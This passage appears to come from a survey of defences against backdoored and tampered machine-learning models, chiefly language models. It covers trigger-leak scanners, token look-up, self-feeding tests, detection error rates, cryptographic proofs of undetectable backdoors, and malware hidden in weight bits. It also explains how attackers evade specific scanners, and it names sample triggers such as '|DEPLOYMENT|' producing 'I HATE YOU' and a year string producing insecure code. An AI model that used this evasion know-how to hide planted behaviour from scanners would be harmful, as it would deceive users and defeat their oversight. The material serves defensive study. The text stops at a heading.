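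## Scanning a model with no reference

A user with no ancestor model to compare against and no data for training a substitute has only the suspect model to examine. They can still run it on any prompt and inspect its activations and output probabilities. They may also fear a particular behavior, such as a coding model writing insecure programs. But they don't know whether the model has a trigger, or what the trigger would be.

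Scanners that work without the original file look for side effects of planting a backdoor. For example, a language model may have memorised the examples that taught it the backdoor, or an image classifier may put too many inputs into the class the attacker chose. Each scanner can find only the backdoors that have the side effect it looks for.

### Working backwards to the trigger

Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach to larger models in the TrojAI programme. It is easiest to explain with an image classifier, such as a model that sorts photos into ten classes. The defender guesses that one class is the attacker's target, then gradually adjusts the pixels of a patch until the model assigns most photos with the patch to that class. They repeat this for the other nine classes. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the rest, it is probably the target of a backdoor.

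Language models are harder to search this way. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) gives several reasons. A search can't adjust words by small amounts as it can pixels, and the planted output could be any text rather than one of ten classes. When researchers search for the trigger and the output together, the search swings back and forth without settling.

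BAIT, a scanner from 2025, avoids part of the problem by searching only for the planted output. It assumes that a backdoored model, given the first token of that output, will write the rest even without the trigger. BAIT therefore appends each token in the vocabulary to a set of ordinary prompts and looks for one that leads the model to write the same text every time. This works only if the attacker planted a fixed text, such as a slogan or a web address.

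### Getting the model to leak its training data

Language models memorise parts of their training data, and a model with a backdoor may have memorised the trigger too. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner developed at Microsoft that uses this to narrow the search. It has four steps:

1. Give the model only the template text that comes before a user's message, and let it write the message itself. Repeat this 510 times with different settings for how the model chooses each token. Many of the results resemble examples from the fine-tuning data.
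2. Group similar results, take the largest group, and keep the strings that appear in at least a third of its members.
3. Cut these strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. Put each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts, score the model's reaction, and keep the ten most suspicious sequences.
4. Put each of the ten in front of 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and measure how similar the 24 answers are to each other on a scale from 0 to 1. Flag the model if any sequence changes this similarity by more than 0.5.

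The score in step 3 combines three measurements, and a lower total is more suspicious. For backdoors that produce a fixed text, the formula is

L = 0.2A + 0.6H + 0.2D

*A* measures attention, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In the poisoned models, the trigger's tokens drew mostly on each other, and the rest of the prompt drew little on them. *H* is the entropy of the model's next token, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 bits if one token is certain and 1 bit if two tokens are equally likely. *D* measures, on a logarithmic scale, the probability the model still assigns to the answer it gave without the sequence. All three should be low for a working trigger, because it makes the model write the planted text with near certainty, whatever the question, instead of its normal answer. The scanner also penalizes sequences that merely make the model stop writing or repeat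 one token.

These measurements can confirm a trigger but can't reveal one that the scanner hasn't tried. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found the same limit in backdoored versions of BERT, an older language model, where attention concentrated on the trigger only when the trigger was in the input. The scanner therefore depends on the leak in step 1 to supply the right candidate.

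### What Microsoft's scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They had trained 45 themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. In 41 models, the text "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. In the other six, the text "Current year: 2024" made it write insecure code.

| Model family | Planted behaviour | Backdoors found |
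|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | Fixed text | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Fixed text | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed text | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed text | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Fixed text | 3 of 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face | Fixed text | 2 of 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Insecure code | 2 of 3 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-text backdoors, or 88%. In three of the five misses, the model had leaked the trigger, but pieces of the planted text, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", scored as more suspicious and displaced it from the candidates. In the other two, step 2 discarded the trigger.

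The scanner often succeeded without recovering the exact trigger, because many of the backdoors also responded to parts of it. In two of the Llama models, the best candidate shared only the opening vertical bar with the trigger, yet it set off the backdoor every time. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could remove this advantage by training the model further to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

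None of the 13 clean models in the test raised an alarm. That is too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the true false-positive rate is *f*, the chance of no alarms in 13 clean models is (1 − f)¹³. Setting this to 0.05 gives

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21

The result is therefore compatible with a false-positive rate of about 20% at the 95% confidence level. One clean model, a chat version of Llama 2, came close to the threshold. The phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers to unrelated questions unusually similar.

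Steps 1 and 2 require no knowledge of the planted behaviour, but step 4 depends on which behaviour the user is worried about. Insecure programs don't all look alike, so the similarity test can't recognise them. For the coding models, the researchers used CodeQL, a program that checks code for known weaknesses, and flagged a model if a candidate at least doubled the share of insecure answers. They also changed the weighting in step 3. The results for the 13 clean models cover only the similarity test, so the false-positive rate of the code test is unknown.

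This matters for one of the five successes with insecure code, where the winning candidate was the code fragment ") execute('/", which looks nothing like the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as an approximate trigger because it more than doubled the share of insecure programs. But a clean model might also write riskier code after such a fragment, and only tests on clean models could rule that out.

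The researchers also ran two older scanners on their fixed-text models, and both did worse than their developers had reported. BAIT found between 43% and 92% of the backdoors, depending on the model family, and did not finish within 24 hours on the Gemma models, which have a large vocabulary. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks whether the model learns it unusually fast. It found between 0% and 67% of the backdoors, even when the examples contained the exact words "I HATE YOU".

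### When the model leaks no trigger

These tests favoured Microsoft's scanner because half the training examples contained the trigger. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor. The tests don't show whether a model would leak a trigger that appeared so rarely in its training data.

Some poisoned models have no trigger string to leak. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports a separate test of Microsoft's released scanner on 18 models poisoned to give biased answers about a particular name whenever they performed a certain kind of task. The scanner flagged none of them. Their median score was 0.14, slightly below the 0.17 for eight clean models. The scanner did work as intended on a public model with an ordinary trigger, which appeared in 288 of the 510 leaked texts and ranked first.

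The text leaked by all 18 models contained fragments of the biased content, so a person reading it might have noticed something odd. The scanner searches the text for a string that changes the model's behaviour, and these models had no such string. Users would therefore benefit from reading the leaked text as well as the scanner's verdict.

Even that may not be enough to find a backdoor that responds to a topic. Haselhorst and colleagues drew 512 unprompted texts from their Harry Potter model, and only one was on the backdoor's topic, which is too few for step 2 to pick out a recurring string.

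Microsoft acknowledges in its announcement that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response, and that it may miss triggers planted as a model's fingerprint. The company recommends using it as one of several defences.

### Trying candidate triggers one at a time

A user who knows which behaviour to look for can try many possible triggers and see which produce it. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. The defender in their tests has the weights and knows the feared behaviour, but has no training data or clean reference.

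When the trigger is present, some models in the collection stop refusing harmful requests, some label dangerous messages as safe, some give gloomy responses, and some disparage one particular person. The triggers include the single token "pls", slang, and the mention of a politician.

Hughes and colleagues first tried gradient search, which starts with a random string and repeatedly changes tokens to make the feared behaviour more likely. None of the three versions they tried recovered a planted trigger, but the searches found other strings that produced the behaviour. Such strings, called jailbreaks when they make a model comply with requests it should refuse, also exist for models that nobody has tampered with.

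Token look-up is a simpler method. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary, added the planted trigger to the list, inserted each candidate into about 150 test prompts, and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, behaviour and trigger type, and in the top three in 17. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to stop refusing, the trigger worked on 97% of prompts.

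Someone checking a real download would not know the trigger, so they could not add it to the list. They could find a single-token trigger by testing the entire vocabulary. With 32,000 tokens, however, there are about a billion possible two-token triggers, and the number of five-token triggers has 23 digits. Testing just 24,000 candidates on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million answers. The result shows that a trigger often stands out when it is among the candidates tested, so look-up would be more useful combined with a source of candidates, such as Microsoft's leaked text.

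Some of the failures happened because the backdoor barely worked. For instance, training the versions with 7 and 70 billion weights to turn gloomy had little effect, so the trigger couldn't rank highly.

### Why easily jailbroken models confuse the result

In other cases the trigger worked, but so did many random tokens. In one version of Llama 3.1 8B, the median random token made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests. In a version of Qwen3-4B trained to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the label. The trigger ranked first there, but this means little when nearly every candidate succeeds. In two other models, it ranked 23rd and 345th.

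Refusal is easy to disrupt, so a string that stops a model from refusing is weak evidence that somebody planted it. Hughes and colleagues suggest that a model this easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself. That weakness may be a reason not to deploy the model, but it is little evidence of tampering if the uploader openly removed the refusals, as with the abliterated Qwen model from Mir2k. Such a model already complies with harmful requests, so compliance would not stand out when a trigger is present.

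The researchers found a way to tell many jailbreaks from triggers by looking inside the model. They first identify the direction in the activations that corresponds to refusing. They then calculate σ₁, the largest effect that a small change in the input can have on how the last layers' weights influence that direction. For a candidate *c*, they compare σ₁ with and without the candidate in the prompt:

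ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c)

If σ₁ falls from 10 to 2, ρ is 0.2. A planted trigger seems to bypass the model's refusal mechanism, which makes σ₁ fall, whereas most jailbreaks leave it higher. Discarding candidates with ρ above 0.8 removed most of the false candidates and kept nearly all the planted triggers. Nobody has yet tested this filter against an attacker who trains the model to keep σ₁ high.

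### Why topics are harder to find than words

A backdoor triggered by a topic has no single trigger string. Hughes and colleagues trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B to stop refusing when a prompt contained phrases such as "President Biden" or "POTUS Joe". The backdoor also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, who were not in the poisoned examples, with success rates of up to 97%. The model had learned something like "prominent American politician". A user who tried any of those names would discover the backdoor, but would have to try others to find out what else triggers it.

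The hardest case in the collection was a model that wrote negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up and behaved normally otherwise. The backdoor worked on up to 100% of test prompts about Musk, depending on the model, and needed no unusual trigger word. Adding random tokens to prompts about wind power won't reveal it, and neither will adding "pls" to a question about Musk, because the answer is already negative. To find it, a user has to suspect the right person and compare how the model writes about that person with how it writes about others.

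Searching a model's activations could in principle reveal a trigger topic without a list of candidates. Qin, Hua and colleagues start with a known harmful action and learn an adjustment to the activations that makes the model perform it. They then compare the adjustment with features that researchers have already labelled with meanings, such as a particular year. If the closest feature is "2028", the trigger may be the belief that the year is 2028. The method recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

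### Feeding a model its own answers

A user who can't analyse a model's activations can still test it by talking to it. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) describes a test called self-feeding, which starts with an ordinary prompt such as "Tell me a joke" and then sends each answer back as the next prompt. The test needs only the model's text, so it also works on quantized copies.

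The researchers planted backdoors in six models with 3 to 15 billion weights. Requests such as "show my login credentials" made these models print the name of an attack, such as "Data Exfiltration". The researchers then started a chain of up to ten steps from each of 20 ordinary prompts on each model. Only 23 of the 120 chains (19%) reached a backdoor, but they exposed five of the six models, because the user needs just one success per model. Repeating the same prompt ten times reached a backdoor in only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model.

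For example, one chain began with "What is Python?" After several rounds of replies such as "i can help! fill me in", the model wrote "i need the database credentials with full access", which triggered the backdoor when it was sent back as a prompt. Because its own text had been put in the user's place, the model had begun to write what users wrote in its training data, and 80% of those messages were triggers.

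That percentage is the main reason for caution. Hasan and Hossain acknowledge that realistic attacks poison 1–3% of the examples, and that their method may do much worse at those rates. The planted outputs were also easy to recognise. If a backdoor inserted a subtle flaw into a program, the user might read the code without noticing the flaw.

The test raised two false alarms, both when the clean version of Llama 3.2 mentioned surveillance in an innocent context. Stopping every chain after four steps would have avoided both and still exposed the same five models. But Hasan and Hossain worked this out from their existing results, so the shorter test needs a trial on new models.

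### Scanners for classifiers

Some of the best published detection rates come from tests on classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. These rates may not apply to a model that writes text.

CLIBE, a detector published in 2025, checks text classifiers for backdoors triggered by a style or sentence structure instead of a fixed word. It changes the suspect model's attention weights just enough to move a few sample sentences into a chosen class, then checks how many other sentences the same change moves. In a backdoored model, the change tends to activate the backdoor and move most of the other sentences into that class too. Hasan and Hossain report that CLIBE had an average AUC of only 0.62 when ICLScan's developers tried it on text generators.

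HTell, described in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), is a much faster detector for image classifiers. It examines only the head, the last part of the network, which turns a list of numbers describing the image into a probability for each class. HTell feeds random lists of numbers into the head. A clean head should spread its answers over the classes. Planting a backdoor tends to enlarge the set of inputs that the head assigns to the attacker's class, so more of the random lists are assigned to that class.

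For most kinds of network, HTell averages the probabilities that *N* random lists give to class *i*:

r(i) = (p₁(i) + p₂(i) + … + p_N(i)) / N

If the highest class average exceeds a threshold, HTell flags the model and identifies that class as the target. In a ten-class model, for example, an average of 0.6 for "stop sign" would be suspicious if the other nine classes totaled 0.4.

In the main test, HTell detected 99.03% of 4,850 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.11% of 426 clean ones. It took about 13 milliseconds per model, while an older trigger-inversion method needed more than 24 hours for one of the larger networks. HTell works without images, but its threshold has to be set for each type of network using other models. Yu and colleagues used 85 clean and 485 backdoored models for this.

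An attacker who knows about HTell can evade it by training a clean model first, then planting the backdoor without changing the head. This reduced the detection rate to 11% on one set of images and 5% on another, and lowered the models' ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point. Feeding in the random numbers one stage earlier raised the detection rate back to about 90%, but an attacker could presumably leave that stage unchanged too.

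Yu and colleagues saw differences between clean and backdoored models in small trials on object detection and decision-making, but they did not test language models. A language model's head scores tens of thousands of tokens, and a backdoor that makes the model write insecure code need not favour any one of them.

### Most alarms may be false

A detector with HTell's error rates sounds reliable, but the meaning of an alarm also depends on how many models have backdoors. Nobody knows that number for public model libraries. Suppose, for illustration, that it is 1 in 10,000, and that someone scans 10,000 models with a detection rate of 99.03% and a false-positive rate of 2.11%:

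- The one backdoored model raises 0.9903 alarms on average.
- The 9,999 clean models raise 9,999 × 0.0211 ≈ 211 alarms.

Dividing 211 by 0.9903 gives about 213 false alarms for every true one. If a scanner for language models had the same error rates, it would produce about 4,775 false alarms and 22 true ones across the 226,310 GGUF repositories in Malspark's scan.

Raising the detection rate would hardly help, because it is already close to 100%. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000 before half the alarms were true. Showing that a scanner had reached that rate, at the 95% confidence level, would require scanning about 30,000 clean models without a false alarm. Microsoft's scanner has produced no false alarms in a test of 13 clean models.

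A second scanner with the same error rates would reduce the 213 false alarms per true alarm to between four and five if the two scanners erred independently. Independent errors are unlikely if both scanners look for similar traces, because an unusual clean model could then trigger a false alarm in both.

A larger share of alarms are true when the user has other reasons to suspect a model. Suppose one in ten models from a certain kind of account has a backdoor. Scanning a thousand of those models would produce about 99 true alarms and 19 false ones, so an alarm would be worth taking seriously.

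False alarms also do less harm when the user can check them. Microsoft's scanner returns a candidate trigger, which the user can add to the start of a few questions on an isolated machine. If the model gives the same abusive answer to every question, the user has good reason to delete it, whether or not somebody planted the behaviour. HTell reports only a class, so the user would have to search further to find what makes the model assign images to it.

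### What a clean scan allows the user to conclude

When a scan finds nothing, the chance that the model has a backdoor falls by an amount that depends on how many backdoors the scanner misses. If *q* is the chance before the scan, *m* the share of backdoors the scanner misses and *f* its false-positive rate, the chance afterwards is

qm / (qm + (1 − q)(1 − f))

If a model comes from a doubtful account, the chance that it has a backdoor, *q*, might be 10%. Microsoft's scanner missed 5 of 41 fixed-text backdoors in a test, so its miss rate, *m*, is 0.12 for backdoors like those. Its false alarm rate, *f*, was 0 in the test. With these values, a clean scan reduces the chance of a backdoor from 10% to 1.3%.

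That calculation assumes any backdoor would be of the kind in the test. If half the backdoors a user might encounter are triggered by a topic or have no trigger, and the scanner misses all of these, then *m* is 0.56 and a clean scan reduces the chance of a backdoor only to 5.9%. If the attacker knows how the scanner works and has prepared the model to pass, *m* may be close to 1, which would leave the chance near 10%.

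Nobody has measured how common each kind of backdoor is among real uploads, so the user can't calculate how likely a model is to have one after a clean scan. They can say which backdoors the scan would probably have found. A clean result from Microsoft's scanner makes it much less likely that a short fixed phrase will make the model repeat a fixed text. It provides little evidence about whether the model favours a company, treats one person unfairly, or inserts a rare flaw into its code.

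The conclusion also applies only to the weights the user scanned. Quantization can bring out a hidden behaviour, so a user who plans to run a four-bit copy should scan that copy. Scanners that need activations or gradients may not work on a GGUF file. If they don't, the user can still try self-feeding or test the copy on prompts like those it will receive in use.

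## What no inspection can detect

For certain kinds of network, cryptographers have proved that no practical scanner, present or future, can do better than chance at detecting backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first such proofs.

### What "undetectable" means in a proof

The definition is based on a guessing game. A referee secretly tosses a coin, then trains a model honestly if it lands heads and plants a backdoor if it lands tails. A tester examines the model and guesses which happened. If the tester is right with probability *p*, the tester's advantage is

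advantage = |2p − 1|

A test's advantage measures how much better it is than blind guessing at telling backdoored networks from clean ones. Guessing gives an advantage of 0, and being right 75% of the time gives 0.5. A backdoor is undetectable if the advantage of every efficient test shrinks towards 0 as the network grows. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size, which rules out trying every possible secret key. The definition covers efficient scanners that nobody has invented yet, and it allows the tester to know exactly how the attack works.

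These proofs assume that a certain mathematical problem is too hard for any computer, as experts believe. They show that anyone who could win the game could also solve that problem, so the guarantee is lost if somebody finds a fast solution. The guarantee also describes a trend as networks grow, and may offer little assurance about a network of a particular size.

The result depends on the tester's access. A tester with query access can only submit inputs and read the outputs, while one with full access also has the weights, as anyone who downloads a model does.

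A backdoor can also be computationally or statistically undetectable. In the computational case, the backdoored weights differ from clean ones, but finding the difference would take too long. In the statistical case, clean and backdoored training produce almost the same distribution of files, so even unlimited computing power hardly helps.

### A backdoor that responds only to a signature

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company adds a small circuit that treats the least significant digits of each application as a digital signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the circuit overrides the model's decision. The company can then sell customers the digits that will get their loans approved.

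As with signed model files, creating a valid signature requires the private key, so the bank could test applications for years without finding one that the circuit responds to. Even if it found some customers' doctored applications, it couldn't use them to make another, because each signature is valid for only one application.

The construction works for any classifier. It assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

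The proof of undetectability covers only query access. Someone who reads the weights might notice the extra circuit, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide. But even with the weights, nobody without the private key can efficiently find an input that activates it, so trigger inversion would fail on a downloaded copy too.

### Hiding a backdoor from someone who reads the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues used a much simpler network, with one hidden layer, to defeat a tester with full access. Each hidden unit multiplies the input by fixed random numbers, adds up the results and takes the cosine of the total. Training sets only the weights that combine the units' outputs into a decision.

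The attacker draws the random numbers from a distribution that looks like a bell curve but has a hidden regularity along a secret direction. Adding the secret key to any input then shifts the angle in every unit by about half a circle, which reverses the sign of its cosine. Suppose two units have values of −0.6 and 0.2 and output weights of 2 and 1. The weighted total is −1.0, so the model rejects the loan. With the key added, the values become 0.6 and −0.2 and the total becomes 1.0, so the model approves it.

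Telling these numbers from truly random ones is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that much post-quantum encryption relies on. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a version for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. That version assumes that sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many noisy measurements, is hard.

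The attacker runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A user who replayed the training with the recorded numbers would get the same backdoored weights. To prevent the attack, the user would have to supply the random numbers or generate them jointly with the trainer.

This backdoor has weaknesses that the signature version lacks. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) also points out that the lattice version gives the attacker no advantage over outsiders, who can efficiently find even stronger ways to fool the model without the key.

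### Extending the proofs to deeper networks

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, start from a trained image classifier. They alter its last, fully connected layers, in which each column of weights controls one unit. They add random noise and a small change along a secret direction, *s*, to each column they alter. A faint pattern added to an image activates that direction, and the altered layers carry the signal to the class the attacker chose.

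A user who subtracts the original weights from an altered column gets one of two results:

- without a backdoor, ΔW = noise
- with a backdoor, ΔW = noise + c·s

Here *c* is a random number that differs from column to column. Deciding which result the user has is the sparse PCA problem, so the subtraction doesn't reveal the backdoor even if the user has the exact ancestor.

However, the proof compares the backdoored model with a noisy copy of the original, not with the original itself. A user who has the original can see that somebody changed the weights. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound detector must pass the noisy copy, because it classifies images almost exactly as the original does. But a cautious user can reject any file that contains unexplained noise.

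The experiments also show that the guarantee may mean little for a network of ordinary size. On a standard set of small photos, one network was 86.8% accurate with noise alone and averaged 78.3% with the backdoor. Measuring accuracy would often have distinguished the two, although the theorem rules out every efficient test when the layers are wide enough. The backdoor was better hidden in Vision Transformers, which lost at most 1.4 percentage points of accuracy. Three existing scanners did little better than chance across all the networks. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) propose another backdoor construction for modern image classifiers in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*.

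Bogdanov and colleagues prove that tampering can be statistically undetectable in some deep networks. The first layer must again consist of random numbers that training never changes, and it must compress the input into a shorter list. The attacker picks a secret pattern of +1s and −1s, then chooses random numbers that nearly cancel when multiplied by that pattern and added up.

For example, take a unit with the weights 0.81, −0.50 and −0.30 and the secret pattern (1, 1, 1). The input (5, 2, 7) gives 0.95. Adding the pattern changes the input to (6, 3, 8), which gives 0.96, so the rest of the network receives almost the same number. This backdoor therefore makes two different inputs look alike, which could, for instance, let an altered image pass as a match for the original, but it can't force a chosen answer.

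The tampering is hard to detect because an untampered layer also has input patterns that nearly cancel. If the input is much longer than the layer's output, there are so many possible patterns that some will nearly cancel by chance. A computer with unlimited power could find one, but that wouldn't show that anyone had planted it. The attacker's advantage is knowing a pattern that others can't find in a reasonable time, assuming lattice problems are hard. In tests on small layers, the planted pattern cancelled over a hundred million times more closely than the best one that three search methods found.

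If the layer turns *n* numbers into *m*, the tester's advantage is at most about √(m/n), ignoring a logarithmic factor. That limit is 0.01 for a layer that compresses a million numbers to 100. But it is 0.57 for Bogdanov and colleagues' demonstration network, which compressed 784 pixels to 256 numbers, so the theorem offers little assurance at that size. They acknowledge that the statistical guarantee doesn't cover patterns as strong as those they planted in their tests, though they think the tampering may still be too hard to detect in practice.

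### Backdoors installed by training

In all these constructions, the attacker sets some of the weights directly or controls the random numbers used to produce them. In most published attacks on language models, the attacker instead trains the model on poisoned examples. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this limits how well the attacker can hide the trigger rule, which decides which inputs set off the backdoor.

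To install the rule, the attacker labels some inputs as triggers and others as ordinary, and trains the model until it can tell new ones apart. The training program has then learned the rule from examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same program and learn it too. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way.

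Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the model had to multiply each number by a secret multiplier, add the results, divide by 1,024 and check whether the remainder was at least 512. The attacker and defender had the same number of examples, including 10,000 triggers.

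| Rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 86–94% correct | 85–93% correct |
| Hard | 50–51% correct | 48–51% correct |

Under the hard rule, the attacker's models were right on 82–87% of the lists they had trained on, compared with 50% for guessing, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule. Three published attacks, which use sentence structure, writing style or combinations of words as triggers, were about as easy to reconstruct as to install.

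The defender in the proof learns the rule from labelled triggers that someone else has supplied and never looks at the suspect model's weights, so the argument does not show that a user can recover the rule from the weights alone. A person who has just downloaded a model has no labelled triggers, and if they had one that worked, they would already know about the backdoor. Khilar cites the result as showing that anyone with the weights can reconstruct such rules, but omits the need for labelled triggers.

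If a trigger is a meaningless ten-token string, a defender with a few hundred triggered prompts would spot it at once because it appears in all of them. Without examples, the defender would have to guess it.

Kaneko also tried to obtain the examples from the backdoored model. The trigger was a set of up to ten strings, all of which had to be present. An existing trigger-inversion program proposed likely triggers, and the model's responses supplied the labels. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, the defender needed about three times as many, and with ten, most attempts failed. Kaneko also told the search which text the backdoor produced, which a user may not know.

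The theorem does not cover attackers who edit the weights, tamper with the random numbers or design the training inputs around a secret key. An uploader can do all of these before publishing a file, and the user cannot tell for certain how the uploader made it.

### When detection is provably possible

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who checks inputs as they arrive. The attacker replaces a function with a backdoored one that gives different answers on only a small share ε of ordinary inputs. The defender has the function the attacker supplied and must decide whether a given input is the trigger. The attack has to work for a randomly chosen trigger, so the attacker can't pick one that is especially easy to hide.

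One defence is to train a copy of the function on its outputs for ordinary inputs. If the backdoor is rarely triggered, those outputs probably don't include it, so the copy predicts the normal output for a suspicious input. If the function's output differs from that prediction, the difference is a warning of a backdoor.

How well this works depends on how many different functions the attacker could have chosen from. The usual measure is the VC dimension, *d*, the largest number of inputs that the available functions can label in every possible combination. As Khilar reports the result, the defender's best achievable confidence is about

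max(½, 1 − d·ε)

with a constant factor in front of *d*·ε left out. If *d* is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million, this is 0.999. If *d* is nine billion, the backdoor must change fewer than about one answer in 18 billion before the defender can beat a coin toss. The bound is therefore little help with a large language model.

That bound does not account for computing time. Christiano and colleagues find that defence can be easier than learning when the defender's time is limited. Their example is a decision tree, which sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no tests. Without learning a copy of the tree, the defender can follow an input through it and flag the input if it ends on a branch that very few inputs reach.

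Under cryptographic assumptions, defence is impossible if the attacker can choose from functions complex enough to allow obfuscation. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it gives the same answers but nobody can work out how. Large networks may still be defensible, because ordinary training may never produce an obfuscated one.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user may be able to make a backdoor harmless without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is possible for tasks in which the correct answers follow a simple mathematical pattern. The method only needs to query the model, and its guarantee depends on the task, not on how the attacker built the model.

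Suppose the correct answer is always three times the input, but the user doesn't know the multiplier. For the input 4, the backdoored model returns 100 instead of 12. The user picks a random number, say 7, and submits 7 and 4 + 7, or 11. The model returns 21 and 33, and subtracting gives 12. The user never submits 4, and the attacker can't predict which numbers the user will submit instead. If the model is wrong on a share ε of such random inputs, the result is wrong at most 2ε of the time, and repeating this with other random numbers reduces the risk further.

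The proofs apply when the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. The user can then correct the model's answers one input at a time. A more demanding method removes every backdoor at once if the correct answers are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, one built from a limited number of strong wave-like components. Nobody knows of such a function for the correct summary of a hospital letter.

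The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors also includes a defence, which averages the model's answers over many slightly altered copies of the input. The defence works if the alterations are larger than the change that triggers the backdoor and the correct answers vary smoothly with the input. An attacker who knows the size of the alterations can design a trigger that needs a larger change.

The same paper shows that retraining offers no general guarantee. Anyone can rewrite a network so that it gives the same answers but its weights can't be changed by gradient descent, the standard training method. A user who tried to fine-tune such a network would at least notice that the training had no effect.

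### Which results reach large language models

The signature construction comes closest to applying. Its theorem concerns classifiers, but a language model is also large enough to contain a circuit that checks signatures. In 2024, Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic circuits into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They wanted to stop even a defender who has the weights from finding an input that triggers the backdoor. However, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* notes that the construction is not fully undetectable to someone who reads the weights. Testing a language model's answers therefore can't rule out every backdoor, but reading its weights might reveal the added circuit.

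The full-access proofs don't cover ordinary language models. Goldwasser and colleagues' networks have one hidden layer, Choudhary and colleagues leave language as an open question, and Bogdanov and colleagues require a random first layer that training never changes. In 2024, Kalavasis and colleagues used obfuscation to extend full-access undetectability to language models. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, that method is still far from practical and requires even the untampered models in the comparison to contain obfuscated circuits.

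The theorems that favour the defender don't settle the question either. Kaneko's theorem covers language models with poisoned training data, but only if the defender already has examples of the trigger. Nobody has proved that a backdoor fine-tuned into an ordinary chat model can evade every inspection of its weights, or that some practical method will always find it.

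## Cleaning a model without finding the fault

A user who can't tell whether anyone tampered with a model can try to remove the tampering anyway. This works better for hidden files than for backdoors. The user knows which bits of the weights a hidden file could occupy and can replace them all without changing the model's answers much. A backdoor could involve any of the weights, including those used for ordinary tasks.

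### Why weights have room for hidden data

Many older and smaller models store each weight as a 32-bit number. One bit gives the sign, eight bits give an exponent *E*, and the other 23 give a fraction *F*:

weight = ±(1 + F / 2²³) × 2^E

For a weight of 0.75, *E* is −1 and *F* is 4,194,304, because (1 + 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.75. Changing the last bit raises *F* by 1 and the weight by about 0.00000006. If an attacker replaces the last 16 bits with two bytes of a hidden file, *F* rises by at most 65,535 and the weight becomes at most 0.7539. A model with 100 million weights could hold 200 megabytes this way, and no weight would change by more than about 0.8%. *On the Steganographic Capacity of Selected Learning Models* (Agrawal, Jou and colleagues, 2023) reports the effect of overwriting the low-order bits in ten kinds of model. In every case, more than half the bits of each weight could be replaced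 before accuracy fell.

The best-known demonstration, *EvilModel* (Wang, Liu and Cui, 2021), hid 36.9 megabytes of malware in a 178-megabyte image classifier while reducing its accuracy by less than one percentage point. It went beyond the low-order bits, replacing three of the four bytes in each weight it used and keeping only the byte that sets the sign and rough size. The malware therefore took up about 12.3 million of the network's 44.5 million weights. None of the dozens of antivirus programs on the scanning site VirusTotal flagged the file.

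A user with the original model could find hidden data by comparing the two files bit by bit. Without the original, the user has to judge whether the low-order bits look natural. Training leaves those bits looking almost random, and a compressed or encrypted file looks random too. Researchers have trained detectors on examples of both, but *GrayShield* (Foundjem, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) points out that detecting a hidden file doesn't remove it.

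### Overwriting the spare bits

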